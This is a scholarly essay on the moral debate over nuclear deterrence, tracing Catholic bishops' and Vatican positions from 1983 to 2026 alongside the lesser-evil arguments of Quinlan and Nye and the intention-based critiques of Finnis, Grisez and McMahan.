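The Catholic reviews of deterrence combine two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the permission has lapsed because governments failed to meet its conditions. The other is that deterrence is now more dangerous, or less useful, than when the Church accepted it. If the permission has merely lapsed, fresh progress on disarmament would restore it. If deterrence has become too dangerous to rely on for other reasons, that progress might not be enough.

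In June 1988 about 250 American bishops met at St. John's University in Collegeville, Minnesota, and reaffirmed their conditional acceptance of deterrence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). So neither claim prevailed. The most interesting part of their review dealt with a government programme that the 1983 letter had not discussed and that its supporters presented as the way out of deterrence.

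President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, weeks before the bishops published their letter. He spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Supporters claimed missile defence was morally better than deterrence because it would protect people instead of threatening them. Anyone who had accepted deterrence as a temporary measure seemed to have a strong reason to welcome it.

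The bishops did not, as the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988) explains. They agreed with the goal but objected to judging a policy by its goal alone. An American Physical Society study group had estimated that an informed decision about directed energy weapons, one of the main technologies, would require a decade or more of intensive research. The bishops also saw a risk in the transition, because some forms of the system might fail against a full first strike but work against the weaker retaliation that followed one. A country with such a shield would have more reason to strike first, and its opponent would have more reason to fear that it would.

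They concluded that deployment offered "serious risks and very hypothetical benefits", but that research could continue within the limits of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences. In effect, they applied their disarmament criterion to a proposal presented as disarmament, and rejected it because it would obstruct arms control. This is a sensible refinement of the view. A government doesn't keep its permission just by citing a project meant to produce a safer world, because the project must also be feasible and the route to it tolerable.

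In this episode, the bishops used the criteria to reject a particular programme while leaving the overall permission in place, as they had done in 1983 with missiles suited to a first strike. Neither the letter nor the review stated how many such rejections the government would have to ignore before the permission itself ended.

In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) returned to the question. *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* describes a disagreement among Catholics. Some thought the 1983 judgment remained valid because governments had made large reductions and needed some of the remaining weapons to deter threats that still existed. Others wanted to abandon it because the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to accept that they must eliminate their weapons. These critics added that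 the United States could hardly tell other countries to do without nuclear weapons while it judged its own to be morally necessary.

The bishops kept the permission. They thought there had been progress towards meeting their conditions, but they made those conditions harder to meet. In 1983 the immediate task had been to stop arsenals from growing. Now it was to make deep cuts and ultimately to abolish the weapons, and the bishops wanted the American government to treat elimination as a policy goal, not just an ideal. They called even more dramatic progress "the only basis for the continued moral legitimacy of deterrence". They added a requirement that the nuclear powers use their strength to lead in building a more just and stable international order.

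This was partly a claim that the facts had changed, but the bishops used it to raise the standard rather than end the permission. Their reasoning is sound. If an authority can build a new bridge much more quickly because the price of steel has halved, the old timetable is no longer good enough. Progress that was respectable during the Cold War could count as a stall in 1993, because governments had a far better chance to disarm. But the bishops named no new timetable, so the American government could agree that disarmament was urgent and carry on at its own pace.

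### The bishops who said the conditions had failed

In 1998 a group of American bishops in Pax Christi USA, a national Catholic peace organisation, decided that the permission had ended. The organisation's press release put their number at 73. In its statement *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence*, they wrote that for fifteen years they had reluctantly acknowledged that nuclear weapons might have some moral legitimacy, and that "this legitimacy is now lacking".

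They checked three conditions against the evidence. Two came from the 1983 list: that deterrence should serve only to prevent nuclear attack, and that it should be a step towards disarmament. They replaced the list's sufficiency condition with the requirement that deterrence be an interim policy, which the 1983 letter had stated separately.

To show that deterrence was no longer interim, the bishops cited the Stockpile Stewardship and Management Program, a government plan to maintain and modernise the nuclear weapons complex at an estimated cost of $60 billion over about twelve years. They said the Department of Energy's timetable assumed that the United States would rely on a nuclear deterrent until 2065.

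The money alone is weak evidence that the policy is no longer interim. An authority building a new bridge still has to maintain the old one, and a government negotiating disarmament still has to keep its warheads from deteriorating. The date is much better evidence, because it is hard to call a policy interim when its managers have planned it for another 67 years, longer than the nuclear age had lasted at that point.

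The bishops also found that governments had extended the purpose of deterrence. American policy now gave nuclear weapons a role against chemical and biological attack, against countries that had no nuclear weapons, and in defending vital interests abroad, and it still allowed their first use. The case on this condition is the clearest because it depends on the content of the policy rather than the pace of change. In 1993 the bishops' conference had explicitly told the government to reject the use of nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear threats.

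The Pax Christi bishops acknowledged that the United States and the former Soviet republics had eliminated some of their stockpiles, and that Americans were helping Russia to dismantle weapons. They still judged the disarmament condition unmet, because they looked at the direction of policy rather than the number of warheads, and the United States had no intention of eliminating its weapons entirely. A defender of the policy could fairly object that the pope had spoken of progressive disarmament, and that large reductions are progressive even if nobody has promised to reach zero. But the conference had answered this objection in 1993 by asking for elimination as a policy goal.

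Most of this is an argument that the permission had lapsed. The bishops compared the record with conditions they had accepted earlier and found that governments had failed to meet them. They also believed that the facts had changed, and that deterrence was more likely to fail in a world without the discipline of two opposed blocs. At the end they condemned deterrence as "morally abhorrent", which is stronger language than either argument needs.

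Some of the signatories had never been comfortable with the permission. Winters (1982), in *Nuclear Deterrence Morality*, reported that Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle was refusing to pay half of his federal income tax to protest nuclear deterrence, and that Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo had urged workers at a local weapons plant to consider resigning. Both men signed the 1998 statement. This doesn't weaken their evidence, but a government could reply that they had made up their minds sixteen years before they examined the record. The finding would have carried more weight if most of the signatories had been bishops known for defending the permission in 1983. The signatories also signed as individuals, and the conference as a whole had kept the permission when it last addressed the question in 1993.

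### From a lapsed permission to a condemnation

The Vatican moved more slowly in the same direction. The Holy See Mission, which represents the Vatican at the United Nations, says Vatican diplomats pressed harder to abolish nuclear weapons as the central promise of the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained unfulfilled. In 2006 Pope Benedict XVI called it "completely fallacious" to argue that nuclear weapons bring security.

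The Holy See gave a fuller assessment in December 2014, at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, a paper issued by its mission in Geneva, described possessing nuclear weapons as morally problematic even for deterrence and said the time had come to affirm "the immorality of their possession". Clarke (2014) reported that the paper listed accidents, malfunctions and close calls that might have led to nuclear war. The paper also argued that deterrence now encouraged other countries to leave the non-proliferation system and build their own arsenals.

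At a press conference in Vienna, Archbishop Tomasi said that the Church had always opposed nuclear weapons but had accepted deterrence during the Cold War as a way of avoiding something worse. Now, he said, it was returning to the principle that possession and use were "not at all acceptable". He was treating deterrence as an exception that had lapsed, so the change in 2014 didn't require a new moral principle.

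Vatican officials gave both the unmet disarmament condition and the new dangers of a world with more nuclear powers as reasons for no longer accepting deterrence. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* reported the first as a complaint that the pace of disarmament was too slow. If that was the main problem, a new series of treaties could make deterrence acceptable again, but treaties between Washington and Moscow might make little difference if the problem was the number of nuclear powers.

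Later Vatican texts favour the second explanation, and one of them adds words to a papal quotation that support it. The Holy See Mission quotes John Paul II as having accepted deterrence in the "current conditions of the Cold War", but the words "of the Cold War" do not appear in the sentence as the American bishops quoted it in 1983 or as Winters quoted it in 1984. The addition may be a fair guess at what the pope had in mind, but it affects when the permission ended. A permission tied to the Cold War expired in about 1991 regardless of how the disarmament talks were going, whereas one tied to progress could have expired during the Cold War. Okin thought that the conditions for progress were going unmet in 1984.

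Gregory Reichberg, who wrote the main essay in Nebel and Reichberg's collection, reports the Holy See's explanation that its break with earlier teaching is more apparent than real, because the same principles can lead to different conclusions when circumstances differ. This explanation accounts well for the claim that deterrence is no longer acceptable, but less well for the statement that possession is immoral, which sounds like a judgment on the weapons themselves. If possession is immoral in itself, it was immoral in 1982 too, and John Paul II was wrong to allow it.

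In his own message to the Vienna conference, Pope Francis (2014) wrote that deterrence and the threat of mutual destruction "cannot be the basis for an ethics of fraternity", and that nuclear spending squandered the wealth of nations. His argument did not depend on whether the old conditions were met. When he condemned possession outright in November 2017, he pointed to the catastrophic effects of any use and to the risk of an accidental detonation. At Hiroshima in November 2019 he again called possession immoral. These statements go beyond the view that permission ends when progress stops, because nothing in them suggests that a government could regain permission by reopening negotiations.

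Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has kept to this position. When he presented his first encyclical in May 2026, he described nuclear disarmament as a continuing service to peace and said that artificial intelligence also needed to be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that make it an instrument of domination, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). In the introduction to a collection of his speeches that July, he wrote that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament" (translated in Hoffman, *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade*, 2026). At a general audience in November, he called for an end to the arms race, as ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race* reported. His argument is about what brings peace, so it would apply equally if the nuclear powers had kept every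 promise they made in the 1980s.

### No deadline and no judge

Thirty-five years passed between John Paul II's message and Francis's condemnation of possession. Catholics who agreed about the principle could disagree widely about when the permission ended. Okin saw no serious attempt to meet the conditions in 1984, the bishops' conference still found enough progress in 1993, the Pax Christi bishops found too little in 1998, and the Vatican announced its change of position in 2014. In 2000, for example, a Catholic missile crew officer who wanted to follow the Church's teaching would have had trouble learning whether he still had its permission.

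The bishops of 1983 set no deadline for disarmament to reach a given point and gave nobody the task of declaring failure. They did ask for continual public scrutiny of government policy on the deterrent, and by 1988 they had a committee to evaluate it. But without a deadline, this scrutiny could go on indefinitely. Reviewers could conclude each time that progress was real but too slow and that governments must do more, and still leave the permission in place.

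The bishops set no time limit on their permission to threaten nuclear retaliation, although they did set limits on other measures in the same letter. They encouraged the United States to take "independent initiatives", small unilateral steps meant to draw a matching step from the Soviet Union. Each would last for a defined period, and if the Soviets did not respond, the United States would no longer be bound by it. The bishops' example was President Kennedy's decision in 1963 to stop nuclear tests, which led to the partial test ban treaty.

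A serious argument for leaving the date out is that disarmament needs two sides, and a deadline that binds only one of them gives the other a reason to wait. If the bishops had said that American deterrence would become unacceptable in 1990 unless the superpowers had agreed on deep cuts, and the American government had felt bound by this, Soviet negotiators could have refused every proposal and watched their opponent disarm alone. The bishops could also say that, as pastors, they lacked the expertise to judge how quickly two governments could dismantle their arsenals.

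This is a reason not to set a deadline that ends in unilateral disarmament, but a deadline can have a smaller consequence. The bishops could have said that if there were no deep cuts by 1990, they would oppose all new nuclear weapons and stop describing the policy as acceptable. Soviet negotiators would have gained little by waiting for the deadline to pass, and the American government would have had something to lose.

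The withdrawals that did come made modest demands. The Pax Christi bishops asked the United States to join the other nuclear states in a process leading to the complete elimination of the weapons, not to dismantle its arsenal at once. If the governments had agreed, they would have kept their weapons for some years during the process, and deterrence in those years would have been a step towards disarmament. They would therefore have met the main condition of 1983 again. So while a safe exit is still possible, ending the permission requires nearly the same thing of governments as insisting on its conditions. The difference is in what a government may do until it complies. While the permission stands, a government can modernise its weapons and argue that this is consistent with eventual disarmament. Once the permission has lapsed, that argument no longer justifies modernisation, and anything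 that prolongs the government's reliance on the weapons makes the wrong worse.

The view can be correct even if no deadline was set, because a permission can expire without anyone announcing it. But someone who holds the view needs a way to tell when this has happened. Asking the people who gave the permission to review it whenever they like works poorly, because to end it they would have to admit that their earlier hopes were mistaken, and they can usually cite a recent treaty or speech to justify waiting a little longer.

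It would help if permission expired unless it was renewed. The bishops could have accepted deterrence for five years at a time and required a vote, with published findings on each of their criteria, to renew it. In 1988 they would probably have renewed it, and in 1993 they could have cited the arms reduction treaties. To renew it again in 1998, a majority would have had to explain publicly how a plan to rely on nuclear weapons until 2065 was consistent with an interim policy.

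## The view that permission lasts as long as stopping would be worse

Sir Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who had worked mainly in the Ministry of Defence, argued that nuclear deterrence was justified because the alternatives were worse. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), a reply to the American bishops that he wrote in 1984, he said that nobody should accept deterrence in the hope of escaping from it soon. He thought governments would probably need it for a long time, so a plan to rely on nuclear weapons until 2065 would probably not have surprised him.

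On this view, a delay in meeting the exit conditions matters only if it changes whether stopping would be worse than continuing. Suppose a road authority keeps a weak bridge open until it can build a new one, because the only detour runs along a crumbling cliff. Even if the new bridge is ten years late, the authority may keep the old one open as long as the old bridge hasn't become weaker and the cliff road hasn't become safer.

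### Choosing between bad options

Quinlan thought that everyone who judges nuclear weapons has to take one of three positions, each facing an objection that would normally be fatal. People who condemn both use and possession must explain why only unscrupulous governments should have the weapons for the rest of history. People who think some uses could be right must explain how such a weapon could ever be discriminate and proportionate. People who allow possession but never use must explain how a weapon that nobody may fire can deter anyone. Since these positions cover all the possibilities, a grave objection to one can't settle the matter. We have to "compare appallingly difficult options", he wrote, and choose the least difficult.

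Quinlan complained that the bishops had ruled out the other positions without examining the drawbacks of their own. He read their letter as allowing the possession of nuclear weapons but not their use. On that reading, if deterrence failed and an aggressor was winning, the West would have a duty to accept defeat, however brutal the aggressor. Until then, its policy would be an openly declared bluff. Quinlan conceded that this might work for some years, because no enemy could be sure it was a bluff, but he doubted that it would survive decades of crises and changes of government. A missile crew officer who followed the bishops would also spend his working life rehearsing something he had resolved never to do.

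Most of these drawbacks grow with time, so it matters how long deterrence will last. Quinlan gave two reasons to expect that it would be a long time. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can't be erased, so even after complete disarmament a country losing a major war might build them again. The two main blocs were also too hostile to trust each other, and he thought a radical political change was unlikely to come soon enough to affect policy at the time.

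He was wrong about the politics. The Berlin Wall fell five years after he wrote, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years later. This doesn't refute his method, but anyone who had accepted deterrence on his grounds in 1984 needed to make the comparison again in 1992.

### Continuing, stopping alone and stopping together

If one of two hostile nuclear powers keeps its weapons, both sides stay armed, and every year brings some risk of a war that destroys them both. If both disarm under inspection, that risk falls a long way, though not to zero, because either might rebuild its weapons in a crisis. If one disarms alone, its rival stays armed and no longer has to fear nuclear retaliation.

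Stopping a dangerous practice alone can be worse than continuing it, as well as worse than stopping together. If one of two nuclear rivals disarms, the danger needn't fall by half. The other can then attack or issue an ultimatum at much less risk to itself, and allies that relied on the disarmed country for protection may build their own weapons. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls the Cold War slogan that it was better to be red than dead, and warns that a country which disarmed without a response from the other side could end up both red and dead.

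No country can choose joint disarmament by itself. In any given year it can either disarm alone or stay armed while it seeks an agreement, and defenders of deterrence think it should stay armed. A breakdown in talks may strengthen this argument, since facing a rival unarmed is more worrying when it has just walked out of negotiations. On this view, the permission is strongest when relations are at their worst, whereas under the bishops' criteria it would be weaker then.

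Whether continuing is the lesser evil depends on the estimates. The philosopher Douglas Lackey compared the same options and rejected deterrence. He argued, as he explains in *Immoral Risks* (1985), that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If lives are the main measure, deterrence is better only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely as such an attack would be after disarmament. For deterrence to be better with a 1 per cent annual chance of war, the chance of an attack after disarmament would have to be above 15 per cent, but with a 0.1 per cent chance of war, it would only have to be above 1.5 per cent.

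Lackey did not believe that deterrence passed this test. McMahan (1986) set out a related argument that accepting a higher chance of a bad outcome can be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a much worse one. This argument too supports unilateral American nuclear disarmament, combined with a non-nuclear defence.

Quinlan would have disputed the figures on both sides of Lackey's comparison. He believed deterrence was highly stable, and he considered conquest by a tyranny like Hitler's or Stalin's an appalling calamity even apart from the deaths it caused. Both men could accept that the lesser evil is the right choice and still disagree about whether to keep the weapons. A government that says the alternative is worse is therefore making a factual claim and owes the public some evidence for it.

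### Lower risk without a date for abolition

In November 1985 the American bishops saw "increasing evidence" that governments were not meeting their conditions for accepting deterrence. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, mentioned this the following June in The Christian Science Monitor's *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*. He offered five maxims of his own, which also appear in his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986):

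1. Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
2. Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. Minimise harm to innocent people.
4. Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
5. Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

Nye argued that the maxim about innocent people does not require immediate disarmament, because a step that seriously weakened deterrence would merely move the risk from one group of innocent people to another, and might increase it for everyone. But he thought the United States could stop aiming missiles at Soviet cities without losing much deterrent effect.

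None of the maxims sets a date for abolition. In 2023 Nye still called abolition a worthy long-term goal that was not credible in the near term, and argued that governments should concentrate on making nuclear use less likely. He supported this with a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and governments cut it by a fifth each year, the yearly chances (1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on) add up to 5 per cent for all time. Nye thought people could live moral lives with that probability.

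The total stays at 5 per cent only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk levels off, the total keeps growing for as long as the weapons exist. Nye's position therefore has its own progress condition, which concerns the likelihood of war rather than the number of warheads. A government could meet it with better communications and safer command systems, without shrinking its arsenal.

Nobody can measure the annual probability of nuclear war the way inspectors can count warheads. Nye himself pointed out that one year's risk affects the next, as when the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened leaders into taking more care in 1963. An official who claims to have cut the risk by a fifth since last year can't prove it, and a critic can't easily disprove it.

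### Deterrence after Ukraine and New START

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave defenders of deterrence new evidence, some of it unwelcome. Peter Watkins, a former senior official in the British Ministry of Defence, weighed it in Roberts's *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a collection of essays by people who had worked on nuclear policy. He wrote that Russia had used its nuclear arsenal as cover for a conventional war and that fear of escalation had kept other powers from intervening directly to stop the suffering. Russia's conduct and nuclear threats also suggested that deterrence might be more precarious than its supporters had argued.

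However, Watkins thought that NATO's nuclear weapons had given Ukraine's neighbours the confidence to send it arms. He also took the invasion to show that it was folly for democracies to give up nuclear weapons while dictatorships kept theirs. He judged the moral case for deterrence "somewhat bloodied, but as yet unbowed". Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, also called the invasion a failure of deterrence, but counted it as a success that Ukraine had not been conquered and nuclear weapons had not been used.

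The war affected church teaching too. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, a 2025 memorandum from the Protestant Church in Germany held that nuclear weapons must remain outlawed but that possessing them might be necessary as a deterrent. RPTU's *No Faith in Nonviolence*, a critical essay, quotes the memorandum's statements that the weapons "cannot be ethically justified in any way" and yet that possession could be "politically necessary". Quinlan would not have accepted this combination. Keeping the weapons is ethically justified if it is the least bad option and breaks no moral limit, but if it does break one, political necessity doesn't make it right.

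New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) predicted that the world would become more uncertain and more dangerous for everyone, but said another extension would not have solved the underlying problems, such as China's unwillingness to take part. Global Security Review's *No Treaty, No Panic* denied that the treaty's end threatened stability.

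Someone who thinks that permission depends on progress would find the loss of the treaty close to decisive. But a person who compares outcomes can accept RAND's prediction and still oppose disarming alone, because the treaty's end makes keeping the weapons more dangerous without making it safer to be the only side without them. The prediction does count against another option, an unrestrained build-up.

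Some defenders of deterrence no longer seem to regard it as an evil. *Why Nuclear Weapons Are Still Needed*, by the Catholic campaign group TFP, called for an end to the START treaty and described rejecting deterrence as "sinfully and criminally negligent". Quinlan and Nye both wanted governments to make deterrence less dangerous and to rely on it less, and anyone who defends it without that aim is approving of it rather than tolerating it.

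### Alternatives that the agent has removed

A comparison can only include the options still available, and the agent may be the reason others are gone. Nye gives an example, though he apparently doesn't see it as a difficulty. He would like the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but thinks it should have done so in the 1990s, when tensions were lower. In the 2020s, such a promise might alarm allies and lead some of them to build their own weapons.

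If he is right, an American official can truthfully say that the promise is now too risky, partly because earlier officials let the safer moment pass. Similarly, a road authority might let the local ferry close and then explain that the weak bridge has to stay open because there is no other way across. If the authority kept letting alternatives disappear, it would always have a good excuse for keeping the bridge open.

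The usual reply is that closing the bridge would punish the town for the authority's mistake, which is a good reason not to close it now. But letting the ferry close was also a choice, and the authority should have compared its options then too. An American president deciding in 1995 whether to make the promise should have done the same. If we apply the lesser-evil view at every date, the neglect was wrong even when continuing afterwards is permissible.

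The list of options can also be too short from the start, as when a government compares keeping its present arsenal only with having none. Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in Roberts's collection that the superpowers built more than ten times as many weapons as deterrence probably required. If so, giving up every warhead unilaterally might have been worse than continuing, but giving up half might have been better.

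### Marginal risk and the five states

Marginal risk is the risk that one actor adds to what others impose anyway. A small nuclear power such as Britain can argue that giving up its weapons would barely reduce the danger of nuclear war while the United States and Russia keep theirs. This may well be true, but the danger can grow quickly if everyone reasons this way.

Suppose that five states have nuclear weapons, and that each arsenal has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would ruin all five. The total annual chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. One state considers a new missile that would raise its own arsenal's chance to 1.2 per cent and the total to about 5.1 per cent. Its leaders believe that holding back while their rivals build would raise their chance of being conquered by 0.5 percentage points, and they consider conquest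 as bad as the catastrophe. They build the missile because it would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk and avoid 0.5.

The other four do the same, and the total reaches 5.9 per cent. If each state keeps raising its own figure by a fifth every year, the total after five years is 11.8 per cent, although no single decision has added as much as half a percentage point. A state that then gave up its arsenal would still face a 9.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from the other four. Its leaders could correctly say that most of the danger came from the other states.

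Each government has correctly worked out whether to hold back alone but has ignored what the five could do together. If they had all agreed not to build the missiles, none of them would have fallen behind and the total would have stayed at 4.9 per cent.

Any of the five states could have offered not to build its missile if the others agreed to the same, with inspectors to check. If the others had refused, it could still have built the missile and lost very little. Marginal risk may therefore excuse a state for not stopping alone, but it doesn't excuse failing to make the offer.

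The offer also has to be one the others could reasonably accept. May describes how, under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have inspected all nuclear facilities, while the United States kept its own bombs until that authority was operating. The Soviet Union, which was hurrying to build a bomb, rejected both conditions. It might have rejected any plan, but a proposal that lets the country proposing it disarm last is weak evidence that the country has tried.

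### Duties during a stall, and reasons to stop

People who defend a practice as the lesser evil can't just wait for stalled progress toward ending it to resume. If the danger justifies so much caution about stopping, it also justifies a lot of effort to make continuing safer. Nye lists ten principles for avoiding nuclear war, and governments could apply several without a treaty, such as limiting the damage accidents would do and planning how to end a war if one begins.

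They also have to keep the alternatives open. Quinlan later dismissed demands for negotiation as "mere posturing" where the political conditions for it did not exist. But in the same passage, which Heather Williams quotes in Roberts's collection, he saw real work to do in identifying the conditions disarmament would need and the mechanisms for carrying it out. Similarly, a road authority that can't yet afford a new bridge can still survey the riverbed and buy the land.

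Finally, they must make the comparison again when the facts change. Nye thought that anyone whose plan depends on a long chain of uncertain events needs a reasonable prospect of success before acting, and he called failing to check "culpable negligence". Under such a rule, a government could not justify keeping the weapons by citing its predecessor's comparison. It would have to publish its own, with the options it considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

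Quinlan named three beliefs on which his case rested, so an opponent can tell what evidence might persuade a defender like him to stop. He believed, among other things, that deterrence was very stable and that any security system in which the West gave up nuclear weapons would be far riskier. Frequent false alarms or narrow escapes would count against the first of these beliefs. A lasting change in a rival's politics, or a reliable way to detect hidden weapons, would count against the second.

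His third belief was that the West could not justify a substantial arsenal if no use of it could ever be right. This limits how far the comparison with giving up the weapons can justify keeping them. Quinlan argued that a strike that killed a hundred civilians as a side effect could be a proportionate way to defeat a tyranny's aggression, but one that killed a hundred million could not, so there must be a crossover point between them. If research showed that every strike large enough to deter would pass that point, perhaps because of its effects on the climate, his view would require the West to give up its weapons even if that made conquest more likely.

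Events are harder to interpret. Watkins blamed the failure to deter Russia partly on weak threats, since the United States had ruled out a military response and Germany had blocked some of the toughest economic measures. He may be right, but no event could change defenders' minds if they take peace as proof that deterrence works and war as proof that there was too little of it.

They could guard against this by stating their estimates before the next crisis. An official who puts the annual chance of nuclear war at 0.1 per cent could say how many false alarms would raise her estimate to 1 per cent. On Lackey's ratio, she could then still think deterrence was the lesser evil only if she believed that a disarmed country faced more than a 15 per cent chance of attack each year, instead of 1.5 per cent.

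## The views that the practice is wrong from the start

The American bishops and Sir Michael Quinlan gave different reasons for accepting nuclear deterrence, but agreed that a government could practise it for a time without doing wrong. Other writers thought it was wrong from the start. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987) concluded that it was unjustifiable, and Grisez held that governments had to renounce it at once. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, also called deterrence immoral, but thought governments might have to continue it until they found a way out.

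### The intention to kill the innocent

In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez wrote that morality required the West to oppose the Soviets but also forbade it to intend to kill innocent people. McMahan (1985) sets out this kind of argument in three steps in *Deterrence and Deontology*. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence threatens. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do. And deterrence works only if somebody conditionally intends to use the weapons in those ways.

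A conditional intention is a settled plan to do something if a certain event occurs. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka gives the example of a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The neighbour keeps quiet, so nobody dies, but the man is still as bad as a murderer, or nearly so, because only luck kept him from killing. On this argument, a government that means to destroy Moscow if the Soviet Union attacks is in the same position, however long the peace lasts.

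The first step is the easiest to accept. McMahan allows that a small strike on a remote base might kill few civilians, but a country can't base its deterrent on threats of such small strikes. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether any threat strong enough to deter could be right to carry out. Some people say the citizens of an aggressive state share the blame for its attacks. Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, answers that fallout would also harm people in other countries, who are noncombatants on any view.

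The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey tried to avoid the problem by proposing that the West aim only at military targets and let the prospect of the civilian deaths such strikes would cause anyway frighten the enemy. He thought nobody would intend those deaths, because they would be a side effect. Walzer replied that a strategist can't depend on civilian deaths to make his plan work and then disclaim them. If strikes on missile bases killed hardly anyone nearby, Ramsey's threat would lose much of its force.

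In a 1982 article, Grisez wrote that the trouble with the deterrent was the intent to kill that the American threat included, not that its weapons were nuclear or even that it deterred. This helps to explain why he thought the deterrent had to end immediately. A road authority needs years to replace a weak bridge. A government also needs years to dismantle thousands of warheads, but it can stop intending to fire them today. McMahan points out that the argument commits its supporters to an announcement that the government won't use its weapons even in retaliation.

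In a lecture from the same period, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez said that everyone who shared the intent should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent at once, whatever the Soviet Union might do. In a passage that the philosopher James McGray quotes in *Is the War-and-Peace Pastoral Inconsistent?* (1985), Grisez said he had no doubt that the Soviets would "reduce us and other Western nations to puppet states". He did not think that this could justify keeping the weapons. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* called the 1987 book a "conservative" defence of unilateral disarmament.

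People who accept deterrence for now usually call it the lesser evil or a step towards disarmament. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez rejected both descriptions. On their premises, a government can't tolerate its own intention as it tolerates a weak bridge or a hostile neighbour. A man who plans to give up murder next year still intends murder this year, and his plan to reform doesn't make that intention transitional. Grisez thought that people who called the deterrent "tolerable" were trying to avoid the implications of admitting that it was evil.

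### Bluffing and staying undecided

The argument would not apply to a government that never meant to retaliate. McGray describes Douglas Lackey's example in which the United States builds silos and sends submarines to sea but secretly disarms every warhead, and only the highest officials know. McGray doubts that thousands of people could maintain the weapons without noticing, and he thinks an exposed bluff would be more dangerous than open disarmament.

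Bluffing is also harder for a state than for a person. In an earlier essay that McGray quotes, Kenny observed that a man can keep a revolver locked in a drawer and resolve never to fire it. But a nuclear power needs military units that are willing to fire on command. McMahan adds that the armed forces choose and train people for that willingness, so the crews have the conditional intention even if the president does not. A presidential candidate also could not campaign on a promise to bluff, so voters who support deterrence authorise a real intention, whatever their leader privately thinks.

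Leaders might instead keep the weapons and put off deciding whether they would ever use them. McMahan invents two small countries to test this. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if a hostile power attacks. The leaders of Incertia have studied the moral argument and deliberately avoid deciding, though they know they might well retaliate under pressure. Their enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack. As a result, Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to fire nuclear weapons, even though it is less likely to fire if attacked.

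The argument from intention condemns Sinceria but not Incertia. McMahan finds this absurd, and it does suggest that the argument is based on the wrong feature of deterrence. He thinks deterrence is wrong because it risks mass killing, not because of the state of mind of the people who run it. In his version of the argument, citizens do wrong, other things being equal, if they support a policy that might lead their government to commit genocide in their name. This doesn't forbid deterrence absolutely, since someone could still defend it by showing that giving it up would have much worse consequences.

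### The charge that the bishops were inconsistent

The bishops' 1983 letter seemed to many readers to accept the argument from intention and then refuse its conclusion. McGray sets out the problem in four claims:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the way that deterrence threatens.
2. If it would be wrong to use them in that way, it is wrong to intend to.
3. If it is permissible to practise deterrence, it is permissible to intend to use them in that way.
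4. It is permissible to practise deterrence.

The first two claims imply that the intention is impermissible and the last two imply that it is permissible, so anyone who wants to be consistent has to give up at least one of the four. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez gave up the claim that deterrence is permissible, while Quinlan gave up the claim that its use would always be wrong. Kavka thought that the bishops had endorsed inconsistent principles, and he attributed this to the way they had written the letter. They had to respect the popes' limited acceptance of deterrence and a Catholic tradition that stresses intentions, and they needed agreement among people with very different opinions.

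One possible defence is that the bishops never quite condemned every use of nuclear weapons, so a government could threaten a small strike on a military target. McGray does not think this works, given the bishops' doubts about limited war and their acceptance of a sufficient deterrent. He also asks why they would have accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament if they thought some uses of the weapons were acceptable.

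McGray's own defence is that deterrence can work without the intention to retaliate. An enemy who sees thousands of missiles can't be sure that an American president's conscience will stop him from retaliating, and this doubt may be enough to deter an attack. The president needn't plan to do anything wrong, but he runs a serious risk of doing it. McGray borrows the Catholic idea of a "proximate occasion of sin", a situation that puts a person in immediate danger of sinning. An alcoholic who works in a bar is in such a situation. He may have to stay for a while if he has no other way to feed his children, but he ought to be looking for another job.

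McGray compares the superpowers to two enemies pointing guns at each other in a small room full of children. If one lowers his gun, he will almost certainly die, and so will the children near him. If both keep their guns raised indefinitely, one of them will eventually break. They have to find a way to put the guns down together.

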